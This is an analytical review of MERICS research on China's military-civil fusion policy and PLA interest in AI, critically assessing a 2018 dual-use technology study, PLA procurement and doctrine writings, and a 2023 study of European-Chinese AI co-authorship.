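# MERICS research on China's military-civil fusion and military AI

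## MERICS, military-civil fusion and the PLA's interest in AI

The Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) is a Berlin research institute that studies contemporary China and advises the German government and parliament. Some of its work covers military-civil fusion, China's policy of joining its civilian and defence economies so that technology, people and money flow between them. The policy concerns Europe because European universities and firms work with Chinese partners on dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a prime example. Three pieces of MERICS work directly address the subject: Nouwens and Legarda's *Emerging technology dominance* (2018), on dual-use technologies; *AI entanglements* (2023), on joint European-Chinese AI research; and a project with the Institute for Security Policy at Kiel University, which produced Junusova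 and Hmaidi's *Europe's research dilemma* (2026).

Stiftung Mercator, a private foundation and MERICS's sole shareholder, supplied 52.6 percent of the institute's funding in 2024, when its budget was just under 4 million euros, according to MERICS's *Governance* page. Governments supply much of the rest. The German government decided that year to give MERICS 500,000 euros annually, and the sponsors of individual projects included three German ministries, the Chancellery, the European Commission and two British departments. The German Foreign Office paid for the 2023 study, and the research ministry pays for the Kiel project. MERICS's rules give it sole editorial control and bar it from accepting money that comes with a say over findings. Ministries can still influence the research by choosing which questions to fund, and a government that has to write rules on research with China has good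 reason to fund studies of the risks.

On 22 March 2021, China's foreign ministry announced sanctions on ten European individuals and four institutions, including MERICS. MERICS (2021) rejected the allegations. The sanctions barred its scholars from visiting China, according to Times Higher Education's *China steps up targeting of European academics* (2021). The ban prevents them from conducting interviews and site visits there, and presumably makes them rely more on documents and databases.

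Helena Legarda, who co-wrote the 2018 study, works on China's defence and foreign policies and their domestic drivers. She came to MERICS from the European Union's delegation to China and a Beijing advisory firm. China Observers once listed her as a research coordinator in charge of MERICS's China Security Project. By April 2026 she was head of the Foreign Relations program, according to the Delphi Forum, where she spoke. Her later work extends well beyond technology and includes 2024 MERICS podcasts on Chinese arms sales and Europe's resilience towards China.

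### How military-civil fusion works

Chinese leaders wanted civilian and military industry to work together long before Xi Jinping. In the 1980s and early 1990s the effort ran in the opposite direction from today's: the state turned arms factories over to civilian goods, with modest success, and little commercial innovation reached the military. From the mid-1990s Beijing went after dual-use technology deliberately and tried to carry commercial advances into weapons, particularly in microelectronics. Then in 2007 Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, called for military-civil fusion "with Chinese characteristics". Few people in the United States paid attention, as Tobin, Goldman and Kurata (2024), in *Beyond Fusion*, recall. (Some writers, Nouwens and Legarda included, call the policy civil-military integration.)

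Xi made military-civil fusion a national strategy in 2015, according to *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a 2026 article in The Diplomat. That year he called on China to "deeply implement" the strategy, and the defence white paper gave it a subsection. The 13th Five-Year Plan of March 2016 also gave it a subsection and named the sea, space and cyberspace as priority domains. In 2017 the Communist Party set up a central commission for military-civil fusion with Xi as its first director. Every province then got its own commission, with an office for daily work. The aim is to "break the barriers between sectors", an official phrase that Lill (2023) quotes in *Chinese Military-Civil Fusion*. These barriers separate ministries, provinces and the army, which cannot easily give one another orders, so it made sense to put the party leader in charge. The strategy gives emerging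 technology special weight because, as Kania (2023) argues in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, the American lead is least secure there.

One way civilian work reaches the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, is through research funding. According to Junusova and Hmaidi, Beijing increasingly awards grants by strategic priority, including military objectives. A civilian laboratory can therefore end up working on a military problem simply because funding is available for it.

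Universities and public institutes also work with the military directly. In 2016 a national marine laboratory in Qingdao and the PLA Navy's Submarine Academy founded a joint laboratory led by a rear admiral. Its members have fitted underwater gliders, which oceanographers use for research, with acoustic sensors so that they can be used to hunt submarines.

The PLA also publishes requests for proposals. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, concludes that the PLA wants to reach companies that have never worked with it. The state-owned defence conglomerates have struggled to develop AI themselves.

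Accounts differ most over private firms. Mike Pompeo, then US Secretary of State, said in January 2020 that Chinese companies and researchers must share technology with the military "under penalty of law". But Unitree, a robot maker in Hangzhou, stated in August 2025 that it had always been a civilian business and that third parties had made every militarized modification to its robots. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an American security outlet, largely accepts this and treats it as the real difficulty, since the party brought the military to Unitree without a direct order, a classified contract or the firm's consent. The PLA also advertises for bids, which it would have little reason to do if it could requisition whatever it liked. Pompeo therefore probably overstated the everyday role of compulsion. Still, Chang, Arcesati and Junusova (2026), in *Embodied AI*, a MERICS report on robots,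 expect that the many Chinese robotics companies trying to keep their distance from non-civilian work may find defence or police ties harder to avoid.

Analysts disagree about how well this works. Lee (2025), in *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy*, credits the policy with speeding up the PLA's modernization. Another article in War on the Rocks identifies procurement reform and military-civil fusion as the two major priorities of the proposed 15th Five-Year Plan, but argues that a system that rewards political patronage over professional competence still holds reform back.

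### A policy without its name

By then the term had nearly disappeared from official Chinese documents. It had become a liability abroad. In 2020 the Trump administration cited military-civil fusion when it barred some Chinese students and experts from the United States and when it restricted investment in companies that support the PLA. *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* traces the term's disappearance. Xi seems to have last used it in public in 2019, which was also the last year it appeared in the government's annual work report. It is absent from the outlines of the 14th Five-Year Plan, issued in March 2021, and the 15th, issued on 13 March 2026. Shandong province's 13th plan had a section on fusion, but its 14th uses the term only once, in the name of a zone in Qingdao.

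One could read this as a sign that Beijing gave the policy up. The article argues that Beijing hid it instead, and most of the evidence concerns organisations that carried on:

- The party's charter still listed the fusion strategy after its revision in 2022.
- References to the central commission's office continue to 2022, and Shandong's commission was still at work in 2025.
- Guangdong's 14th plan has nothing of substance on fusion, yet an appendix announces a separate provincial plan for its "deep development", which the province never released.
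- The joint submarine laboratory in Qingdao took a blander name and kept its research.

This is good evidence that the apparatus survived, but weaker evidence of how much technology passes through it, since a busy provincial office and a nearly inactive one can look the same on a government website. Both examples of continuing research come from marine science (the second is a deep-sea institute in Hainan with a staff member responsible for fusion work). Treating silence as concealment is also risky, because then no official document could ever count against the argument. But the argument has positive evidence in Guangdong's appendix and the renamed laboratory, which would be hard to explain if the policy had ended. Junusova and Hmaidi likewise take fusion to be "here to stay".

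### Intelligentized warfare

The PLA describes its modernization in three stages: mechanization (advanced machinery), informatization (networks, information systems and data) and intelligentization, which adds AI. In intelligentized warfare, AI shapes sensing, decisions, unmanned weapons and the contest to influence perceptions. The stages overlap, and the 14th Five-Year Plan called for the military to speed up all three together. The PLA's doctrine is to paralyse an opponent by striking the nodes that hold its forces together, such as communication networks, sensors and command systems. AI should help to find the weak points and hit them precisely.

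According to CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, the PLA has released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare and deliberately keeps its definitions vague. Researchers therefore rely on what officers write and what the PLA tries to buy.

Takagi (2025), a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, took the first approach in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* The paper reviewed every article on military theory published in 2023 by the PLA Daily, the official newspaper of China's Central Military Commission. Of about 370 articles, 132 referred to intelligentization. Four uses of AI stood out.

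Military decision-making was the most common use, with 40 articles. Some writers expect it to develop in phases. At first, a commander asks a language model about similar wars in history. Later, the model drafts reconnaissance plans, fire plans and whole operations. In the last phase, AI is used in everything from planning to combat. Unmanned weapons were the subject of 27 articles, including proposals for swarms of individually weak weapons and for seizing control of the deep sea to attack ships from below. Another 14 dealt with "cognitive domain operations", which try to influence what people believe and feel. These writers borrow openly from online advertising, proposing to study a target's data and then deliver disinformation or deepfakes to match. The remaining use, situational awareness, had 10 articles, mostly about sorting more sensor data than human staff can handle.

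Writers in the same newspaper openly worry that unmanned weapons could slip out of control or strike first without anyone intending it, and that fighting could move faster than political leaders can decide. They also worry that intelligence data arrives unlabelled and partly faked by the enemy, and that an adversary could poison the training data. Several doubt that methods that succeeded in civilian uses, such as image recognition and autonomous driving, will work as well in battle. That doubt matters because military-civil fusion is based on the hope that civilian technology will also work for the military.

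Takagi attributes the PLA's persistence with AI to a belief that first-class armies design the next form of war while second-class armies respond to it, so judging AI by its present faults would be a mistake. Takagi is sceptical, and compares this belief with the 1920s theory that bombers alone could win wars. The sample is limited to theory pieces rather than orders, and its complaints about ChatGPT concern the models of 2023. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), writing for RAND, an American research organisation, have since reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-related journals and newspapers, along with statements by senior officers.

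Probasco and colleagues studied procurement, which is closer to what the PLA does. They used keyword searches and language models to collect more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, then read a large subset by hand. They focused on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. Decision support is prominent here too, partly because the PLA hopes software will make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. Some requests are for systems that predict unrest or political tension from news and social media. One describes a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many others are for tools to counter American strengths, such as tools that detect US naval forces on and under the sea or counter US satellites. The PLA also wants software to make and detect deepfakes.

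Most of the contracts are small and short, often three to six months, and the researchers found no request for a major weapons system. This looks like broad experimentation, but the requests do not show that anybody delivered a working product. The data leave out classified purchases, and the study does not count requests by type, so "prominent" here reflects the researchers' judgement, not a measured share. Readers cannot easily check that judgement because the documents are no longer online and the study withholds references to individual ones.

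### What MERICS has studied itself

Little of this evidence comes from MERICS. Its researchers mostly take the doctrine as given and study who develops the technology, who funds it and which foreign partners help. Their work on AI leans towards industry and economic policy, as the institute's *Industrial Policy and Technology* page shows. Its large AI report of July 2025 covered China's drive for self-reliance, from chips to language models. The main exceptions on that page are a February 2026 report on China's dual-use satellite internet and a March 2026 podcast on how China uses civil research for its military. In the robotics report, Chang and colleagues note Beijing's long support for military robots and unmanned systems in a short passage about what drives the industry, but they offer no evidence of their own on what the PLA has deployed.

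The institute's Security and Risk Trackers, which assess the risks that China poses to Europe, are closer to Legarda's field but focus more on strategy than on weapons. *China Security and Risk Tracker 01/2026* (Insisa, 2026) is mainly about Taiwan. It discusses the PLA in connection with the purges of its senior officers, which Insisa thinks have left its operational capability intact but may make Beijing more cautious in the short run.

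The 2025 edition, *China Security and Risk Tracker 01/2025* (Legarda and Drinhausen, 2025), does cover AI, as a matter of state security. It analyses China's first white paper on national security, which Beijing released in May 2025. Xi's concept of "comprehensive national security" now covers 20 types of security, with the party's hold on power at the top. The four types added since 2022 are financial, food, data and AI security. Legarda and Drinhausen connect the additions to worries about financial stability, basic needs and technological self-reliance, and expect Beijing to respond more harshly to anything it sees as a threat in these areas. On their reading, Beijing would treat a restriction on AI chips as a security matter as well as a commercial one. They also find the white paper more confident in tone than earlier statements and expect China to be less compromising abroad. Their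 source is a text that Beijing wrote for publication and launched with great fanfare, while the five-year National Security Strategy then in force remains secret.

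## Nouwens and Legarda's 2018 study of dual-use technologies

Legarda wrote *Emerging technology dominance* with Meia Nouwens of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a defence research organisation in London. It came out in December 2018, when most writing on China's technological rise dealt with its rivalry with the United States. Nouwens and Legarda examined what that rise meant for Europe. They looked at six fields: space, cyber, quantum technology, AI, automated systems (mainly drones and driverless vehicles) and robotics.

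Nouwens and Legarda contrast how China and the European Union (EU) organise research. In China the Communist Party picks sectors, sets targets and pays for much of the work. Chinese industrial robots, for instance, were supposed to take half of the domestic market by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025. State banks lend to favoured firms on easy terms, and rules on data and technical standards push foreign competitors into joint ventures. China also buys companies abroad, recruits foreign scientists and sometimes steals what it needs. The EU publishes fairly vague strategies and leaves member states to carry them out. They do so unevenly, partly because they see these technologies as strategic and don't want Brussels to regulate them. Nouwens and Legarda conclude that China was catching up with Europe, or had already passed it, in most of the six fields.

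Nouwens and Legarda rely on policy documents, official targets, press reports and a handful of cases. They don't measure how much technology moved from Europe to China or say what would count as catching up. Their firmest numbers are for armed drones. Between 2008 and 2017 China sold 68 drones that could carry out strikes, compared with 62 American Reapers and Predators, although most of the Chinese ones were early models. They write that Chinese advances in quantum computing seem to have no match in the world, but they describe no quantum computer, only a satellite and a communications line between Beijing and Shanghai that was not yet fully working. In cyber, they report that Chinese writers thought China weaker than the United States.

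### What the study expected of military AI

The pages on AI are mostly about the economy. China wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and its companies had attracted 48 percent of global funding for AI start-ups in 2017. Nouwens and Legarda also saw an advantage in data, citing China's 1.4 billion mobile phone users against 427 million in the United States. The American figure is larger than the country's population, so it presumably counts subscriptions. Phone records are also of little help with some military tasks, such as finding submarines.

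Nouwens and Legarda expected the PLA to build AI into combat drones, drone swarms, cyberattacks, early-warning systems and missiles that guide themselves after launch. In their best example of military-civil fusion, the state-owned defence conglomerate China Electronics Technology Group in 2017 flew what was then the world's largest swarm of fixed-wing drones, using commercial aircraft from a private company, Skywalker Technology. They also mention Guangdong Hongda Blasting, a private maker of basic ordnance, which exhibited a supersonic cruise missile at a Chinese air show in 2018. Exhibiting a missile is easier than selling one to the PLA, and Defense One (2025), an American defence news site, describes a large armed drone from the company Tengden as one of the first known cases in which a firm outside state ownership supplied the PLA with a complete weapon system.

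The most dramatic idea in the study is "brain supremacy", the ability to interfere with or damage an enemy's cognition. Nouwens and Legarda attribute it to two PLA authors, Shen Shoulin and Zhang Guoning, who expect it to replace the older aim of dominating land, sea, air, space or cyberspace. Both endnotes cite articles by the American journalist Bill Gertz, published on the same day under nearly the same headline, so the passage depends on one reporter's account. Readers can't tell whether Shen and Zhang were reflecting official thinking or only their own. The articles on cognitive operations in Takagi's review show that the general theme was real, though their proposals are more modest than a victory that makes every other kind pointless.

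Nouwens and Legarda end their discussion of each field with a box of questions to watch, so readers can now check some of their expectations. One question is whether China would manage to apply AI to its doctrine of striking an opponent's connecting nodes ("system-of-systems" warfare), and so make it hard for American forces to operate around Taiwan or in the South China Sea. The requests that Probasco and colleagues collected and at least one contract show that China is trying. Shanghai Jiao Tong University, a civilian institution, won an order for a maritime "kill web", which links sensors to weapons at sea, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*. The order does not show that the university delivered a working system.

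Nouwens and Legarda also asked whether the PLA would use underwater drones to back its claims in the East and South China Seas, and whether robots would replace soldiers in combat. In 2018 they could point only to tests of remotely operated tanks on obsolete chassis and to continuing research on underwater vehicles. By September 2025 China was parading unmanned ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft that fly beside piloted jets, as The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes. The hardware has clearly advanced, but the questions were really about whether the PLA would trust it in combat, which a parade can't show.

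China's early-warning sensors have also advanced. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, reports that China probably launched two more satellites with infrared sensors in 2024 and early 2025. China's early-warning satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch. However, Nouwens and Legarda's prediction was about the AI that would work with these sensors.

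### How technology left Europe

Nouwens and Legarda think China treats Europe as something like a "technology piggybank". Their main cases cover four routes for acquiring technology: research partnerships, talent, takeovers and exports. In most of these cases, the deal is on record, but the claim of a military benefit comes from a newspaper.

The research partnership is Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system. China joined the project in 2003 and contributed 200 million euros, and the EU barred it in 2007. By then China had seen information about the project, some of it dual-use, and it reportedly built some of this into Beidou, its own navigation system, according to a 2013 Reuters investigation. Nouwens and Legarda do not name a component or design that went from Galileo into Beidou. A military that depends on another power's navigation signal can lose it in a war, so China had good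 reason to build Beidou with or without European help, though the partnership may have saved it time.

Nouwens and Legarda label a quantum satellite project "talent acquisition" on their map of Europe. Anton Zeilinger, an Austrian physicist, proposed the satellite to the European Space Agency, which was too slow to decide. His team then worked with Pan Jianwei of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whose doctorate Zeilinger had supervised, and China launched the satellite in August 2016. These events are well documented, but Nouwens and Legarda offer no evidence for calling the project a "clear case" of cooperation that produced systems the PLA then used. The *Nature* article they cite dates from 2012, almost four years before the launch, and they write in their own chapter on quantum technology that its use in military operations had not yet materialised. The label "talent acquisition" does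 not fit very well either. China gained a partner because a European agency was slow to act, which is a better argument for faster European funding than for keeping Chinese scientists out.

Nouwens and Legarda describe two takeovers. In 2008 a Chinese railway company bought Dynex Semiconductor, a British maker of high-power semiconductors. These were reportedly fundamental to the electromagnetic catapults that launch aircraft from the PLA Navy's new carrier. That claim comes from a 2018 article in The Times, which asked in its headline whether China had used British technology to build a railgun. In 2016 Midea, a Chinese appliance maker, bought the German robot manufacturer Kuka. This deal is more famous, but Nouwens and Legarda claim no military use for it and report only that Kuka's German car-industry partners were worried about keeping research centres in China. The deal's best-documented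 effect was that Germany tightened its takeover rules and, in August 2018, blocked a Chinese bid for Leifeld Metal Spinning, whose machines produce metal parts for aerospace.

The engines are the strongest case, because they ended up in warships. Nouwens and Legarda state as fact that the PLA Navy's Jiangkai I and II frigates use engines from S.E.M.T. Pielstick, a French subsidiary of the German company MAN Diesel & Turbo. They say only that Song-class submarines "reportedly" use civilian diesel engines that Chinese factories build under licence from MTU Friedrichshafen, another German firm. Their sources for both claims are again press reports. Marine diesels are not an emerging technology and belong to none of the six fields, so the best evidence that European technology strengthened the PLA has little bearing on AI.

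Cyber espionage is another route, and it is illegal. In November 2017 American prosecutors charged three Chinese nationals with hacking Siemens and two other companies. Nouwens and Legarda describe the supposed motive, an interest in Siemens's research on guidance and navigation, as a rumour.

Nouwens and Legarda picked cases in which something seemed to have gone wrong, so the cases can't show how often European deals end that way, or how much China would have achieved by itself. Patents give a partial answer to the second question. *Chinese Sputnik Moments?*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research in the United States, covers almost 14 million Chinese patent publications. Fewer than one in ten of those in critical technologies involve an inventor with experience in the United States, and universities have contributed much more than state-owned enterprises. That suggests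 a largely home-grown effort. But this measure covers only inventors with American experience, so it would miss a semiconductor firm that China bought in Britain or an engine it built under licence from Germany. Even narrow dependence on foreign technology can also matter a great deal. Probasco and colleagues found the PLA seeking advanced American-designed chips and using language models that developers had trained on American hardware.

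### Advice to Europe

Nouwens and Legarda wanted Europe to protect its technology better and to produce more of it. Only 12 member states screened foreign investment in 2018. The EU mechanism then in preparation was mostly for sharing information, and each government could ignore the Commission's opinion. They called for something stronger at EU level. If that proved too hard, a group of willing states could coordinate their own rules and admit others later, with EU research money as an incentive to join. This is a sensible fallback, but a Chinese buyer could still go to the countries that stayed out.

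Nouwens and Legarda found that existing EU funding programmes were slow and that none was specifically for dual-use technology. They proposed a dedicated fund, tax breaks and large government-led projects, citing the Apollo and Manhattan projects as models. They said that before spending the money, the EU should assess what its economies and armed forces would need. They also wanted more technical education and an exchange programme between research centres, like the Erasmus scheme for students. They warned against copying China, because the EU lacks the powers and structure to direct industry as China does.

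Nouwens and Legarda wanted Europe to keep cooperating with China on emerging technologies and European universities to stay open to foreign students. They proposed that the EU decide which sectors were too sensitive and limit access to those, and that every agreement with a Chinese partner include clear terms on data sharing and patents. These recommendations are restrained given the alarm they express in the rest of the study. They never say which sectors should be off limits, which is the hardest part. They even list space exploration among the subjects on which Europe and China could usefully work together, after describing space technology as intrinsically dual-use and citing Galileo as a warning.

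### The claim of a "clear advantage"

Nouwens and Legarda argue that China has a "clear advantage" in the pursuit of technological dominance because a one-party state can mobilise government, industry and society together. They write that all major Chinese technology companies quickly embraced military-civil fusion, whereas Western governments met resistance. Their example is Google, which pulled out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to interpret video, after its employees objected.

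Nouwens and Legarda are less sure in their second chapter, where they describe a defence sector that state-owned enterprises still dominate and say that bringing private firms into it "remains a challenge". Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai develop this point in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a brief from the Center for a New American Security in Washington. They list the idea that China has a "clear, perhaps decisive advantage" over the United States among four myths about the policy, and call fusion "primarily aspirational". Chinese experts estimated in 2019 that only 2 percent of the country's private high-tech firms did any defence work, mostly in auxiliary roles, up from less than 1 percent in 2010. Companies with foreign investors could not get the necessary licences. More than 35 investment funds for fusion had announced a total of over $68 billion,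 but some apparently never raised or spent what they claimed. In the United States, Google went on seeking other Pentagon work, while Amazon and Microsoft competed for a large military cloud contract. Kania and Laskai add that Chinese specialists regard the United States as the country with the highest level of fusion.

On this view, Xi's constant attention to the policy suggests that it was going badly. This is plausible, because leaders rarely set up a central commission for something that already works. That doesn't make the policy harmless, and Kania and Laskai see early successes in drones, robotics, launch vehicles and small satellites, which overlap with the fields that Nouwens and Legarda chose. They worry that exaggeration leads to bad rules, such as visa bans that treat every Chinese researcher as a suspect. Two years later, in *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, her testimony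 to a US congressional commission, Kania (2023) put more emphasis on the danger. She still thought seamless integration unlikely, but called the policy a "critical enabler" of Beijing's plans.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has tried to measure civil-military integration rather than rely on such judgements. His 2025 measure compares China and the United States on four channels that connect the civilian and defence economies, and it puts China behind. Raymond Wang's *Guns and butter* (2025) uses more than 116,000 defence-related patents to trace how knowledge passes between the two sectors. Wang concludes that people should moderate their concern about China's "authoritarian advantage". Ding draws on Wang's figures, so the two results are not fully independent. Patents also reveal little about secret work or unpatented software.

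Even so, this is much better evidence than one anecdote about Google, and it counts heavily against the claim about the United States. It leaves open whether China is better than Europe at joining civilian and military work, the comparison that mattered most to Nouwens and Legarda. A country with a low integration score can also still build excellent drones if its civilian industry is large enough.

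More recent contract data suggests that the barriers have fallen somewhat, at least for AI. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) studied 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. State-owned enterprises and research institutions with old military ties still lead, with 11 of the 15 biggest winners. But of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, close to three quarters were "nontraditional vendors", companies that report no state ownership. Two thirds of these firms were founded after 2010. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 14 AI-related defence contracts in the two years, according to OODA Loop.

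These figures are compatible with the estimate of 2 percent, because a few hundred suppliers can be most of the PLA's regular AI vendors and still be a tiny share of China's technology sector. The sums are also small. The 2,090 awards that state a value total $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each on average. The data leave out classified contracts, and some of the vendors almost certainly have state ties that they don't disclose. McFaul and colleagues also say they cannot tell whether military-civil fusion caused the change. Young companies might have bid for this work anyway, because the PLA wanted AI and they were the ones who could make it.

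The 2018 study holds up fairly well on the direction of Chinese policy and the PLA's interest in civilian AI, and its criticism of Europe's patchwork of rules did not depend on China being ahead. Its claim that China had a "clear advantage" has not held up, at least against the United States. Its account of technology transfer is harder to judge. A handful of cases cannot show how much European knowledge reaches the PLA, and Nouwens and Legarda documented no European case in AI, where research spreads more through papers and people than through engines and takeovers.

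## The 2023 study of joint European-Chinese AI research

In November 2023, MERICS published *AI entanglements*, by Rebecca Arcesati, Wendy Chang, Antonia Hmaidi and Kai von Carnap. They examined AI research co-authored by European and Chinese scientists between 2017 and 2022, as well as investment in AI companies, and described some of the laboratories where the two sides meet. They found that almost half of the joint papers had a co-author at a military-linked institution, meaning a Chinese body that the military controls directly or that has close ties to it.

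### How the researchers counted

The researchers searched OpenAlex, an open database of academic publications, for a long list of AI keywords and kept the papers that OpenAlex also labels as artificial intelligence. They included a paper if at least one author listed an institution in China (including Hong Kong) and at least one listed an institution in the EU, the UK, Norway or Switzerland. This produced 36,951 papers, all in English. The figures for 2022 are incomplete because OpenAlex was still adding papers when the researchers collected their data in May 2023.

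The researchers dropped papers with more than 20 authors, since shared authorship on such a long list is weak evidence that two institutions work closely together. They also counted each paper only once per pair of institutions. If two people at Tsinghua University write a paper with one person at Oxford, that counts as one link between Tsinghua and Oxford. They approached about 40 practitioners and experts for interviews, and eight agreed, all anonymously.

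The researchers compared OpenAlex with Scopus, another publication database, for papers by Swedish and Chinese authors. The two usually agreed to within 5 percent, according to the annex that MERICS published with the study. This supports the paper counts more than the subject classifications. The search keywords include "algorithm" and "parameter", which are common in almost every technical field, so the dataset depends heavily on OpenAlex's own subject labels. The most common label is quantum mechanics, with 10,329 papers, ahead of machine learning with 9,278. It is unlikely that more than a quarter of Europe's joint AI research with China is about quantum mechanics. OpenAlex probably applies its labels too freely, and some of the papers may have little to do with AI.

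Companies contributed to 8,457 of the papers. The researchers assigned every company laboratory to the country of its headquarters, so Siemens China counts as German and Huawei Germany as Chinese. A paper by a Siemens employee in Beijing and a professor at a Beijing university would therefore count as European-Chinese collaboration.

### Who works with whom

British institutions took part in 17,266 of the papers, or 47 percent. Germany came next with 4,472 (12 percent), followed by France, Italy and the Netherlands. The British share is probably about right. ReConnect China, an EU-funded research project, found a share of around 44 percent for joint papers on AI, machine learning and big data between 2011 and 2022, according to Science|Business' *Europe overtakes US as biggest artificial intelligence research partner with China* (2023). MERICS also ranks the UK ahead of the entire EU, but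 bases this on another database. In its own data, the EU is narrowly ahead. Of its papers, 19,685 had no British partner, and even if these included all the Swiss and Norwegian papers, more than 17,600 would still involve an EU country.

Joint papers more than doubled between 2017 and 2021, rising from about 5 to 10 percent of Europe's AI papers and from 6 to 8 percent of China's English-language ones. In the UK, their share rose from 11 to 21 percent, while papers with British partners made up only about 3 percent of China's English-language output. Roughly 80 percent of China's AI papers in 2020 were published only in Chinese, mostly without foreign partners. The researchers see a possible British dependency in these figures.

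Any such dependency is largely on people, since most of the joint papers came from ties between individual scientists whose institutions had no formal partnership. The researchers think many authors at European institutions were Chinese nationals studying or doing postdoctoral work in Europe, though OpenAlex records affiliations but not nationalities. On this reading, a British university that cut its ties with China would risk losing some of its own staff and students.

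The dataset covers 2017 to 2022, and newer counts show the relationship growing. Times Higher Education's *Quarter of UK's AI research collaborations done with China* (2025) describes a British Council report in which China's share of the UK's AI research collaborations rose from 18 percent in 2018 to 24 percent. This is a share of collaborations, so it can't be compared directly with the 21 percent of all British papers. Ellis (2025), in *New report shows China dominates in AI research*, summarises an analysis by Daniel Hook, head of the research technology company Digital Science. By 2024 China was the top AI research partner of the United States, the UK and the EU. It published as much on AI as all three combined, and depended on each of them less than they depended on China.

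Part of this growth reflects how much China now publishes. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) allows for that by comparing the number of joint papers with the number expected if countries chose partners at random, given how much each collaborates overall. Between 2000 and 2021, the UK and Germany moved away from China and towards the United States on this measure, while France, Italy and the Netherlands moved closer to both. So British scientists can write more papers with Chinese colleagues every year and still work with them less than expected given China's size.

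### What lies behind "roughly half"

The researchers found 16,386 papers with military-linked institutions. That is 44 percent of the dataset, which they call "roughly half". The biggest group of partners is the Seven Sons of National Defence, seven universities that are civilian in form and supervised by China's industry ministry but supply research and staff to the defence sector. The study lists the number of joint papers for each of 36 partners, which add up as follows:

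| Chinese partner | Entries, 2017–2022 |
|---|---|
| Seven Sons of National Defence, together | 10,051 |
| Xidian University, whose computer scientists support defence and intelligence projects | 1,314 |
| National University of Defense Technology, the PLA's top research university | 1,081 |
| China Academy of Space Technology | 513 |
| China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops nuclear weapons | 493 |
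| Partners listed only as "People's Liberation Army" | 87 |
| 24 others | 435 |
| All rows | 13,974 |

A paper with authors at both Beihang University and Xidian appears under each, so the rows should add up to more than 16,386. Instead, they fall at least 2,412 short of that total, so some of the papers must come from partners that the list leaves out. The annex has a longer list of risky institutions, including Peking University, Zhejiang University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, but does not show which of them were included in the total.

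The rows for the space academy and the nuclear weapons academy also look odd, because each lists exactly 85 papers with Germany, 17 with Switzerland and 10 with Norway. The database probably mixed up the two academies, though the match could be a coincidence.

The listed institutions run directly by the military account for just under 1,800 entries, or about 5 percent of the dataset. Most of the others are universities that do both civilian and defence research. Deciding which institutions to include is a matter of judgement. The researchers left out Tsinghua University, although it does important military AI research and trains PLA students in computer science. Including it would have raised the list's share of the dataset, while counting only the PLA's own institutions would have made that share much smaller.

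### From partners to subjects

Because a list of partners was not enough, the researchers also drew up keywords for four uses of AI: biometric surveillance, cybersecurity, information operations and other military applications. They then looked for papers that matched the keywords and had a Chinese partner with a record in that area. For surveillance, these partners were police bodies and institutions close to them. For cybersecurity, they were China's leading cybersecurity schools and institutions with links to known hacking groups.

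The annex lists 34 of the papers found this way. Some have alarming titles. Cranfield University in Britain and the Beijing Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons, published a paper on missile guidance in 2017. The Technical University of Munich worked with the same institute on controlling the time and angle of an impact (2019), and London South Bank University worked with a Chinese state shipbuilder and another of the Seven Sons on tracking targets with drones (2022). The military relevance of others is doubtful. One, filed under information operations, is about transferring fashion styles from one person to another in pictures, and several are about detecting intruders in computer networks, which defenders need as much as attackers do. The annex also places two American universities, Clemson and Fairfield, in Britain, although both papers also have European partners.

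The researchers do not say how many papers passed the second filter. That number would be far more useful than the 16,386, because it would show how much of the research with military-linked partners was on subjects that might interest the military. The 34 examples show that the problem is real, but they could come from a pool of 50 papers or 5,000.

One of the 34 comes from the Bundeswehr University Munich, which belongs to the German armed forces. In 2022 a researcher there published a study with colleagues from the PLA Information Engineering University, which worked under the PLA branch responsible for cyber, electronic and psychological warfare. The paper applies machine learning to finding buildings in satellite and aerial images. A model trained on pictures of one area often does worse in another, where the roofs and streets look different, and the paper is about transferring what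 the model has learned. That is useful for mapping cities and finding damaged houses after an earthquake, but MERICS points out that an automated targeting system also has to do it. Both the partner and the subject give cause for concern, and it is strange that the European side was a military university.

The researchers say that European scientists often worked with military-linked universities on medical and environmental AI, but they name no such paper. The annex's best contrast to the satellite paper is OPTIMAL, an EU-funded project that uses machine learning to make olefins, a raw material for plastics, without adding carbon dioxide to the atmosphere. Its Chinese partners include Xi'an Jiaotong University and Southeast University, both of which the study lists as risky. A rule based on partners alone would treat the two much alike, though it is much harder to see what the PLA would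 gain from OPTIMAL.

A paper's subject doesn't always show how its methods will be used. The same computer vision methods can help doctors find cancerous cells or help police pick out the facial features of an ethnic group.

### What co-authorship proves

A joint paper shows who worked together and what they chose to publish. To show that the PLA benefited, researchers would have to trace the result from the university to a weapon, a command system or at least a military research programme, and the dataset contains no such evidence. The researchers left out patents and did not look at military contracts. They usually could not tell which part of a university a co-author belonged to. For example, Shenzhen University appears on 581 papers and has a laboratory for automated target recognition, but it is not known whether any of the co-authors work there.

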